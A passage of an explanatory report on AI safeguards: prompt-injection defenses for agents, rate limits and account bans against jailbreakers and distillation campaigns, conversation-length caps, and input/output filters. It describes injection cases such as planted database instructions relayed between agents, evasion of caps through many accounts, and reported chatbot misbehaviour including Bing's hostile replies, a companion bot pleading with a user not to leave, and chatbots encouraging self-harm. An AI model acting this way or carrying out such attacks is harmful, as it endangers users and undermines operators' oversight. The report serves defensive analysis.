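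On these figures, an operator who added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would get fewer tasks finished, with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that reading because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, while a real attacker adapts. They cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested. The case for CaMeL depends more on its guarantee about what planted text can change than on its benchmark score.

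Simpler permission rules may be enough for some operators. Progent checks the name and details of every tool call against fixed rules. Singh and Srinivasa report that, in its developers' evaluation, it reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Completion of harmless tasks dropped only from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent. In SecureClaw's rerun, Progent completed twice as many harmless tasks as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks got through.

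Such rules have trouble when the attack needs the same kind of action as the task. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice and an attacker has changed the account number on it, a rule that allows the payment also allows the theft. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found this overlap in 14 AgentDojo cases, 78 per cent of the group it analysed. A rule for those cases has to depend on the recipient or the source of the account number, which makes it more like CaMeL's labels.

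### Holes in the guarantee

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the database, a second summarised the results and a third sent the message. The database contained a planted line with instructions to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the second included its summary, with the planted line, in its instructions to the third. The third treated all of it as a trusted request and sent the email.

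They fix this by passing instructions and data between agents separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. With this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded. Performance on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points, or by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's labelling. CaMeL marks a value as secret if secret data causes the program to change it, but not if secret data causes the program to leave it unchanged. An unchanged value can therefore reveal whether a bank balance exceeds some amount. The other leak comes from automatic retries. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals something about the secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

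They built a replacement with computer-checked security proofs. On the banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. This suggests that some of CaMeL's loss in task completion is avoidable, though they tested only one of the four AgentDojo areas.

An attacker can also exploit choices that the plan already contains, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, an advertisement looks like a cookie banner. The agent's plan includes clicking cookie banners away, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

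Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness in CaMeL, which checks each action only when the agent is about to take it. Their system examines the whole plan before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, the system rejects a plan without that step and sends the planner a description of the fault so it can try again. The method may reject some safe plans.

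### Wrong rules and tired users

Singh and Srinivasa show that a reasonable rule can still let an agent leak secrets. They had an agent send status reports to an approved service, and planted an instruction to add a secret from the agent's files. A sandbox without network access prevented all the harm they measured, but the agent then completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. To restore the uploads, they let a separate program deliver requests to approved destinations. It delivered both the reports and the secrets, because the rule restricted only the destination.

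The next rule blocked any message containing a complete line from a secret file. Two attacks got around it by sending the password without the label in front of it. A rule that prescribed the report's exact text stopped the attack in both runs, but it also rejected both harmless reports over their formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences let the harmless reports through and still stopped the attack. These were small tests with one model and invented tasks, but a real company could easily make the same mistake.

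When a policy cannot settle a case, the system can ask the user. Willison worries that people who see too many of these questions will say yes to all of them. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that approvals users click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

Tallam and Miller would ask users for approval less often. Reading a calendar would need no approval, moving a file to a shared folder would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data was involved, and a bank transfer would need approval with more than one proof of identity. They haven't tested the scheme on CaMeL. If the model writes the approval request, a planted instruction may influence the description, so ordinary software should show the actual recipient and attachments.

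Permission limits cannot help when the answer itself causes the harm. Suppose the assistant can only read one message and summarise it. A stranger posing as the landlord writes that the rent should go to a new account, and the summary accurately repeats this. The user then makes the payment herself, and the assistant has stayed within its permissions. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning answers for suspicious instructions, but that means relying on a filter again.

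## What do rate limits achieve against a persistent attacker?

Rate limits can slow down an attacker who keeps trying. A filter that misses one harmful request in a thousand is much safer if nobody can send it a thousand requests. But most of the caps AI companies publish are mainly commercial, and an attacker with enough accounts can get around them.

### How a cap works

The simplest kind of rate limit resets an account's request count at midnight, so a user capped at 50 requests a day can send 50 just before midnight and 50 just after. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a smoother method called a token bucket. Each customer has a store of permits that refills continuously up to a maximum, and each request uses one. If the store holds up to b permits and refills at r permits a minute, at most b + r·t requests can get through in t minutes.

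Anthropic caps each customer's requests per minute, text in and out per minute, and spending per month. It also limits how quickly a customer's usage can grow. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes daily caps as well, and a customer has to stop after reaching any one cap. Failed requests count towards OpenAI's per-minute cap, so a program gains nothing by continually resending a request.

Both companies apply their caps to whole organisations. If a shop runs its help desk on OpenAI's model, everyone who writes to the help desk shares the shop's allowance, and one attacker can use all of it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to set a cap for each user, and to cut off or review anyone who exceeds it.

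### Capacity and safety

Anthropic says it caps usage to mitigate misuse and manage capacity. OpenAI mentions fair access, server load and abuse, but its example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests to disrupt it. Google's *Controls*, a list of safeguards for AI systems, has no separate entry for rate limits. The closest entry is access management, which Google recommends as a defense against flooding and reverse engineering of the model.

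OpenAI's usage caps rise as a customer pays more. A new customer enters the first paid tier for $5, and one who has paid $1,000 in total may use up to $200,000 worth of the service each month. That makes sense for sharing out capacity, but a cap meant to stop attackers would rise with trust, which payment doesn't establish very well.

Some limits do have a clear safety purpose. Anthropic may start new customers below its standard limits until they have built up a history, which it describes as part of its fraud prevention. A cap could also count only blocked requests. Someone searching for a jailbreak triggers a filter almost every time, but honest users seldom do, so a low cap would hardly affect most people. It would still restrict a toxicologist whose ordinary questions about poisons trigger the filter.

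### What a daily cap buys

Suppose each attempt to get past a filter succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success and each account is capped at 50 attempts a day, an attacker with one account has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on the first day. He reaches an even chance after 693 attempts, which takes about 14 days. With 100 accounts he can make 5,000 attempts a day, so he reaches an even chance in about 3.3 hours if he spreads them evenly. If the cap lets each account use its allowance all at once, he needs only seven requests from each and could make them in minutes.

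Commercial caps are far higher than 50 a day. Anthropic's lowest standard cap for Claude Opus 5 is 1,000 requests a minute. At that rate, one account could send 693 short requests in 42 seconds if no other control applied.

Cutting the cap from 50 a day to 5 would delay a single-account attacker about as much as making the filter ten times better. Either change would lengthen the attack from 14 days to about 140. But a cap of 5 would make the service useless for most honest work, whereas a better filter might affect honest users very little. The delay helps only if the operator uses it, for example to find and fix the weakness before the attacker finds it.

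Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal. If each failure raised p by 0.0001, he would have an even chance of succeeding within 109 attempts, a total he would reach on the third day.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI company that wanted to copy the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden. The company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a much larger campaign. The failure rate during the tests would have been a very poor predictor of what came next. In general, automated search can find inputs that work if it gets enough queries.

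### When the operator closes accounts

Operators also close the accounts of people they catch. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, leads the operator to close the account with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. The attacker may succeed on his first attempt, or on the second if the first changed nothing, and so on. The chance that an account succeeds before the operator closes it is the sum

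p + (1 − p − q)·p + (1 − p − q)²·p + … = p / (p + q)

With p at 0.001 and q at 0.1, this is about 1 per cent, so the attacker needs about 101 accounts on average. A typical account lasts about ten attempts. Only about one in 200 lasts long enough to use up an allowance of 50, so the daily cap rarely takes effect.

If each new account costs the attacker c, his average bill is

C = c·(1 + q/p)

The attacker pays about $101 at $1 an account and about $10,100 at $100 an account. Doubling q or halving p would raise his bill about as much as doubling the price of an account. Lowering the cap from 50 to 25 would leave his bill unchanged, because the cap doesn't appear in the formula.

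Charging the attacker two cents per attempt would add only $20 to his costs, since he still needs 1,000 attempts on average. Anthropic now uses such charges, along with bans and usage caps, against persistent abusers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Honest customers can also be charged. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic may block a legitimate request and still bill for it.

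The price of an account depends partly on what the operator requires at registration, such as a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. But attackers also steal accounts. In a case from Anthropic's misuse report, criminals used one stolen API key (a code that lets software log in as a customer) for roughly three weeks. A stolen key may come with the higher caps its owner has earned, in which case low starting limits for new customers won't help.

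Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, found a seller offering access to Claude at six cents on the dollar. That price is for usage, not for an account, but a seller could hardly charge so little for long if new accounts were expensive.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

The largest documented test of these controls involves distillation, or training one model to imitate another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

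Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. The total of about 16.6 million averages roughly 690 exchanges per account, though the number probably varied widely between accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

The figures come from Anthropic, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported them as the company's claims. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and details attached to the requests, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same behaviour. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors, and it used the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*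 reports that the three companies named in February, and Alibaba, which Anthropic accused later, did not respond to CNBC's questions.

If the figures are roughly right, they suggest that a detection rate of one in ten is optimistic. If Anthropic eventually closed all 24,000 accounts, it closed one for every 690 exchanges or so, which makes q about 0.0015. At that rate, the attacker in the earlier example would need only two or three accounts instead of 101. Jailbreak attempts are probably easier to spot than copying, because each request in a copying campaign can look harmless, so q for a jailbreaker may be well above 0.0015.

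Anthropic's misuse report, from September, gives enough detail to compare later campaigns with a cap.

| Campaign | Requests | Fraudulent accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | One day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, passing on its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | About 6 |

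A cap of 50 a day would not have affected the average Moonshot or Xiaomi account. Alibaba's accounts sent many more requests, but still fewer in a day than Anthropic's lowest standard cap for Opus models now allows in a minute. The monthly spending cap looks more restrictive. At two cents an exchange, 860 exchanges a day would use up the lowest cap, $500, in about a month. (Anthropic's caps may have been different when the campaigns ran.)

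A strict cap would still have made Alibaba's campaign harder. At 50 requests per account per day, making 3 million requests in a day would take 60,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Someone looking for a jailbreak can stop after one success, but a company copying a model needs millions of answers, so the cap determines how many accounts it must run. Whether 60,000 accounts would be too many depends again on their price. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says that some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of accounts.

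### Monitoring across requests and accounts

Most of the copying requests would have passed any filter that checked them one at a time. One prompt, for example, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which is a normal request at work. Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

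To find patterns like this, the operator has to compare requests from different customers. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic found Moonshot's campaign, which used several types of account, harder to recognise as one operation.

Closing accounts costs the attacker more if the operator can link them. Suppose he spreads his attempts over a pool of accounts, and the operator closes the whole pool when it catches one account. Each pool succeeds before closure with probability p/(p + q), the same as for a single account, so he now needs 101 pools. With 100 accounts in each, that is 10,100 accounts, and his bill is 100 times higher. An attacker who wants one jailbreak can avoid this by using his accounts one after another and keeping them unconnected, but that is difficult for anyone who needs 3 million answers a day.

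Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, but this does not always end a campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

A ban can also make an attacker lose work, on top of having to pay for a new account. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on several recent models, only the account that produced a piece of Claude's encrypted reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it. An attacker who loses the account can't continue with the same material from another. Anthropic has also stopped customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed, because copiers used such edits to make Claude reveal that reasoning. On some models this rule covers only accounts created since 31 August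 2026, where Anthropic sees the most abuse. Honest developers may have to rewrite software that shortens old messages.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data that copiers harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. The methods include the limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier, and measures against repeat abusers, so nobody can tell from the total how much the usage caps contributed. The company also cannot count copying it fails to detect. A fall of this size in the campaigns it knew about would still be a considerable success, even if some copiers found another route.

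Some copiers switched to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, another Chinese company, gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Klein thinks it is very hard to stop such campaigns completely but worth the effort to slow them.

### False alarms and privacy

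Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its safeguards against copying below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even with a rate that low, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when attackers are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are fraudulent, and its monitoring flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and 0.1 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 9,000 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 honest ones. If the operator automatically closed every flagged account, more than half of the closed accounts would belong to honest users.

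Innocent groups can also look coordinated. If 200 students open accounts on the same afternoon and paste in the same assignment, their requests look much like a small copying campaign and may even come from the same network address. Stytch's *Intelligent Rate Limiting*, the documentation for a fraud-prevention product, warns that caps based on network addresses can block ordinary users on a university campus while capable attackers evade them easily. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because attackers exploited those routes most often. As a result, some of the people with the best reasons for using Claude now face more checks.

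Operators can reduce the harm from mistaken bans by slowing a flagged account or asking for proof of identity before closing it. Anthropic asks for identification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail to provide it. A mistaken request for identification does less harm than a mistaken ban, though some users will refuse to give it to an AI company.

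Monitoring across accounts is also more intrusive than a filter, which can score a request and then discard it. The operator has to keep requests long enough to compare them, and investigators may read them. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. In the later campaigns, it also found private information, including names, internal company documents and working passwords, from people who had never chosen to use Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude.

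An operator could store less, such as a numerical summary of each prompt that can be compared with others for similarity. This would protect users better if the records leaked. But a reviewer who saw only the summaries would have trouble telling a copying campaign from 200 students asking about the same homework.

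## Do short conversations and time limits reduce harm?

A request cap counts every message the same, whether it is the first in a conversation or the three-hundredth. An exposure limit ends a conversation, or a day's use, when it has gone on too long, even if every message looks harmless.

Operators have two reasons to want these limits. First, a long conversation can move a model away from its intended behaviour, because the model works from the whole conversation each time it replies. After a hundred messages, the operator's instructions make up much less of that text than the model's own earlier answers. If those answers have turned affectionate or paranoid, the model will most likely continue that way. Second, long use may harm a vulnerable person even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

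When a model drifts, its behavior gets worse as the conversation goes on, and starting a new conversation resets it, so a cap on conversation length suits this problem. Harm to a vulnerable user from long use builds up in the person even if the model's behavior stays the same. Starting a new conversation doesn't undo that harm, so a cap on daily hours is the more suitable limit.

### Five turns with Bing

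In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, with a limited group of users, some of whom talked to it for far longer than a search requires. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports that in one such conversation, the chatbot declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and insisted that he was unhappily married. It also describes an argument about what year it was, in which the chatbot told another user, "You have not been a good user."

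Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions and offered two explanations. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes picked up the user's tone.

The company then capped chats at five turns per session and 50 a day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the old conversation so that the model would not get confused. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* argued that most people would hardly notice, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is weak support for this, because 50 messages are about 25 turns, so the 1 per cent excludes shorter conversations that still went past five turns.

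Users did notice the caps, and asked for longer chats. Five days later the company raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long conversations. According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*, the stricter cap had made the chatbot useless for technical work such as coding. Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* reported that by March the caps were 10 turns per session and 120 a day.

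A five-turn cap prevents long sessions, but neither announcement about the caps includes a rate of bad answers before or after, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Microsoft had seen trouble at 15 turns, three times the length of the first cap. Starting with a cap of 10 might have prevented most of the same bad conversations and annoyed fewer programmers.

### Long conversations with newer models

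Two and a half years later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a similar weakness in ChatGPT, acknowledging that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly responds to a first mention of suicide by recommending a hotline, but much later in the conversation it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

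OpenAI chose to strengthen the safeguards rather than shorten the conversations. In October 2025, the company claimed in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. The Decoder reported that the company also claimed the updated model was over 95 per cent reliable even in longer and more challenging conversations.

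What that 95 per cent means depends on what OpenAI counted. If it counted whole conversations, up to one difficult conversation in twenty goes wrong. If it counted single answers, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 difficult answers has only a 36 per cent chance of containing no bad ones (0.95^20). Either way, the figure is OpenAI's own and covers only its own model. To choose a turn limit sensibly, an operator would need to know how often the same model fails on the same kind of request at turn 5, turn 50 and turn 500.

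The most detailed evidence on very long use comes from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had done them severe psychological harm. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, summarises a study of these logs, which contained over 390,000 messages. When the users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10 per cent. When the users expressed violent thoughts about other people, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

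These numbers are alarming, but they don't show how much the length of the conversations contributed to the harm, because the study had no comparison group of people with equally long logs who came to no harm. The logs averaged more than 20,000 messages per person. Under Bing's first daily cap of 50 turns, or 100 messages, a user could have reached that total in about 200 days.

### When the time itself does the harm

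*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings policy brief, cites research on ChatGPT that found some advantages in moderate use, but more loneliness and lower well-being with heavy, long-term use. Selection probably explains part of the link between heavy use and loneliness, since lonely people have more reason to use a chatbot heavily. JCOTS describes a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, in which depression and anxiety improved after two months but the benefit was negligible after three. This weakens the case for open-ended use, though it doesn't show that longer use is harmful.

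JCOTS concludes that chatbot use correlates with emotional harm, but that there is little evidence so far that particular design features generally cause that harm. One of its sources, a six-month interview-style study, found that conversations about tasks often turned into intimate ones. If that is common, a time limit only on apps sold as companions will miss many of the people it is meant to protect.

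### Reminders and stops

Governments have mostly responded with reminders, which leave it to the user to stop.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Threshold | What happens | Enforced stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, first cap, February 2023 | All testers | 5 turns a session, 50 a day | The session ends and Bing clears it | Yes |
| Character.AI, from late October 2025 | Under-18s | Two hours a day at first, then less | Chat ends for the day | Yes |
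| Character.AI, since 25 November 2025 | Under-18s | None | No open-ended chat at all | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Users in long sessions | OpenAI keeps adjusting it | A suggestion to take a break | No |
| New York, since 5 November 2025 | All users of AI companions | At the start, then every three hours | A notice that the user is not talking to a human | No |
| California, since 1 January 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | Every three hours | The same notice, plus a reminder to take a break | No |
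| China, since 15 July 2026 | All users of human-like companion services | Every two hours of continuous use | A reminder to watch the time | No |

New York's duty is the least demanding. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, and doesn't mention a break. The governor's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting, nevertheless describes this duty as "Interrupt extended use". The California text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires operators to suggest a break, but only to users they know are minors.

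China's rules require providers to remind every user of the time after each two hours of continuous use, according to the full text translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers must also show users who seem dependent a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. Summaries of the rules disagree about who gets the two-hour reminder. The table in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) implies that it is only for users who show signs of dependence. For minors, providers must offer a special mode with optional time limits, but the rules set no number of hours.

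The rules don't cover work assistants, customer service and educational tools that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. If a violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. That is very little for a large company, which has more to fear from the regulators' power to shut the service down.

All these reminders count continuous use. A girl who chats for 90 minutes before school and 90 minutes at bedtime would get no time reminder in China and no break reminder in California. Character.AI's two-hour daily cap would stop her 30 minutes into the bedtime chat.

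The thresholds also have little to do with drift. At one turn a minute, a Californian teenager reaches 180 turns before the first reminder to take a break, 12 times the length at which Bing began to misbehave. Newer models drift less, but none of these laws sets its threshold in turns. The Chinese rules also give no reason for choosing two hours, whereas the workplace noise rule ties its hours to a measured sound level.

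### Whether reminders change anything

No published trial seems to have tested whether break reminders or time caps on chatbots reduce users' distress, or even how much they use the chatbots. JCOTS describes legislators as choosing between the risks of doing nothing and the risks of "untested policy solutions".

The notices may do little. Data & Society, a research institute, spent over a year studying people who use chatbots for emotional support, and the participants already knew they were not talking to a human. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, therefore argues that telling them so is not the most effective way to reduce harm. She proposes reminders that explain the risks and the signs of dependence, and that appear during emotionally heavy exchanges.

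The workplace evidence favours controls that work without anyone deciding to use them, whereas a reminder requires the user to make a new decision each time it appears. The product's design may also work against the reminder. JCOTS lists design features that prolong conversations, such as ending each answer with a question, and Bernstein quotes a companion bot's reply to a user who tried to leave: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" A user who sees one reminder every three hours may receive hundreds of such replies in between.

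A less noticed part of the Chinese rules may therefore do more good than the timer. When a user asks to leave, by button, voice or keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not try to keep the user talking. This helps people who have already decided to leave, and a regulator can test compliance by asking to leave.

Oduro also recommends "time-based downshifts", which make the system less engaging as time passes. After an hour, a companion might give shorter answers, stop asking questions and drop the endearments. This doesn't require the user to decide anything, and it is gentler than cutting them off. An operator could easily test the feature by randomly assigning it to half its users and comparing the two groups' hours and well-being, though a company that earns more from longer conversations has little reason to do so unprompted.

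Games and social media offer only indirect evidence. JCOTS concludes that voluntary commitments by social media companies were largely ineffective. China's real-name registration also sorts minors into a youth mode in games, but they can get around this enforced limit by registering with an adult's identity number or phone number, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Character.AI's limits also depend on knowing who is under 18, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about its age checks as soon as the company announced them.

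### What a fresh start forgets

Clearing the conversation also removes any warning signs in it. Suppose a man writes that he wants to die and reaches his turn limit ten minutes later. He opens a new conversation and asks which bridges in his city are open to pedestrians. The earlier messages would give the model good reason to treat this question as a sign of danger, but without them it looks like a question a tourist might ask.

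OpenAI raised this problem in its August 2025 statement and said it was looking for ways to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. It has since introduced safety summaries, which are notes that keep earlier signs of risk available to the model. OpenAI reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant the summaries improved safe responses by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others. A 39 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 50 to about 70 per cent or from 70 to about 97, so we can't work out from the percentage alone how many unsafe answers remain.

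The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could lead the model to treat a novelist as a suicide risk for weeks. Even an accurate one keeps a record of someone's personal crisis, possibly without their knowledge.

Keeping too much memory between conversations causes the opposite problem. Many companion products store memories of the user to maintain a consistent personality. If those memories include the belief that the user has discovered a secret law of physics, a new conversation starts with the delusion already in place, and the reset achieves little. An operator who relies on short conversations has to carry over the danger signs without the drift. Separating the two requires judging content, so this hard control depends partly on a soft one. Users can also undo the reset by pasting the old conversation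 into the new one.

### Where people go when the time is up

A limit on one product may move people to another. China's two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Both shut down their customised companions when the new rules took effect, while smaller apps kept theirs running. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, sent users to its own companion app, Maoxiang. Chinese media reported that Maoxiang has an anti-addiction system, but Just Security found that its privacy policy says only that the platform "may" require age verification. Users in Maoxiang's minor mode are limited to four personas: three teachers and a homework helper.

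Whether switching chatbots makes people safer depends on which one they switch to. In one study that JCOTS cites, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies more than 80 per cent of the time, while companion chatbots did so only 22.2 per cent of the time. A teenager who leaves Character.AI may therefore well be better off with ChatGPT, but may be worse off with an obscure companion app. A British survey found that ChatGPT was already teenagers' favourite companion, which suggests that many would switch to it.

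Cutting off access can also do harm. Doubao and Qwen users had ten days' notice, and some were losing personas they had modelled on dead relatives or talked to every day for two years. Just Security describes users in mourning and parents who were relieved. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI gave users under 18 almost four weeks' notice, with a daily allowance that started at two hours and shrank. Reducing access gradually seems kinder than ending it all at once, but no one appears to have compared the two.

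A cutoff in the middle of a crisis is worse than an announced closure. A user who has just written that he wants to die should not get a message that his session is over. China's rules require providers to respond to such a user with help and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. An operator could suspend the time limit when a classifier detects distress, but then the people for whom long conversations seem most dangerous would have the longest ones, and anyone who wanted more time could claim to be desperate. Passing the conversation to a trained person before closing it avoids both problems, if the operator has enough trained staff on duty late at night.

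## How well do input and output filters work?

Several of the hard controls need a filter. For example, an operator who wants to ban people searching for jailbreaks needs a filter to recognise their attempts.

Filters have become much cheaper since 2025, and experts now need hours rather than minutes to break the best-defended models. But nobody has shown that a filter can keep out every determined expert, and there are reasons to think nobody will.

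### From word lists to probes

The simplest filter is a word list. A filter that lists "mustard gas" blocks a pupil's question about the First World War, and it misses any request that describes the gas without naming it. A word list is still useful as a first pass because it needs little computation, and O'Brien and colleagues used one this way in their training-data filter.

A trained classifier can respond to context as well as to single words. Operators can also instruct a general language model to judge each request. This handles unfamiliar material better. However, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost.

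An activation probe avoids most of that cost. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the text is harmful.

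The probe adds very little computation because it reuses activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe works only with the model it was made for, because another model's activations mean something different. A shop that builds its help desk on another company's model usually cannot see the activations, so it has to rely on filters that read the text.

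### Anthropic's 2025 system

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks, mainly for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules.

1. Anthropic writes down, in ordinary language, which kinds of content the filters should allow and which they should block. Recipes for mustard are allowed, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
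2. With Claude's help, it generates a large number of example requests and answers for each kind of content. It translates some of them into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. It trains two classifiers on these synthetic examples, and adds harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false alarms.
4. The input classifier checks each request before the model answers.
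5. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it, and can stop it partway.

With synthetic examples, Anthropic can respond quickly to a new kind of attack by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining, without waiting to collect hundreds of real attacks. The classifier checks the answer as it appears, so users don't have to wait for the whole text, but they may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the classifier has enough evidence to stop it.

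Anthropic first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

The company then built a lighter version and tried 10,000 machine-generated attacks on it. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computation rose by 23.7 per cent. The 3,000 hours of testing were done on the earlier version, though people often quote them together with the lighter version's low refusal rate.

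A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. In one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had got answers to all eight, and one of the four had used a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after someone got past them.

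### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers for questions and answers, because an answer may look harmless until it is read with the question. They replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier", which checks the question first, then keeps checking it together with the answer as the model writes it.

This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it increased the compute needed for filtering by half. To reduce that, the researchers added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the more demanding one. The first check can be oversensitive because it never refuses anything itself.

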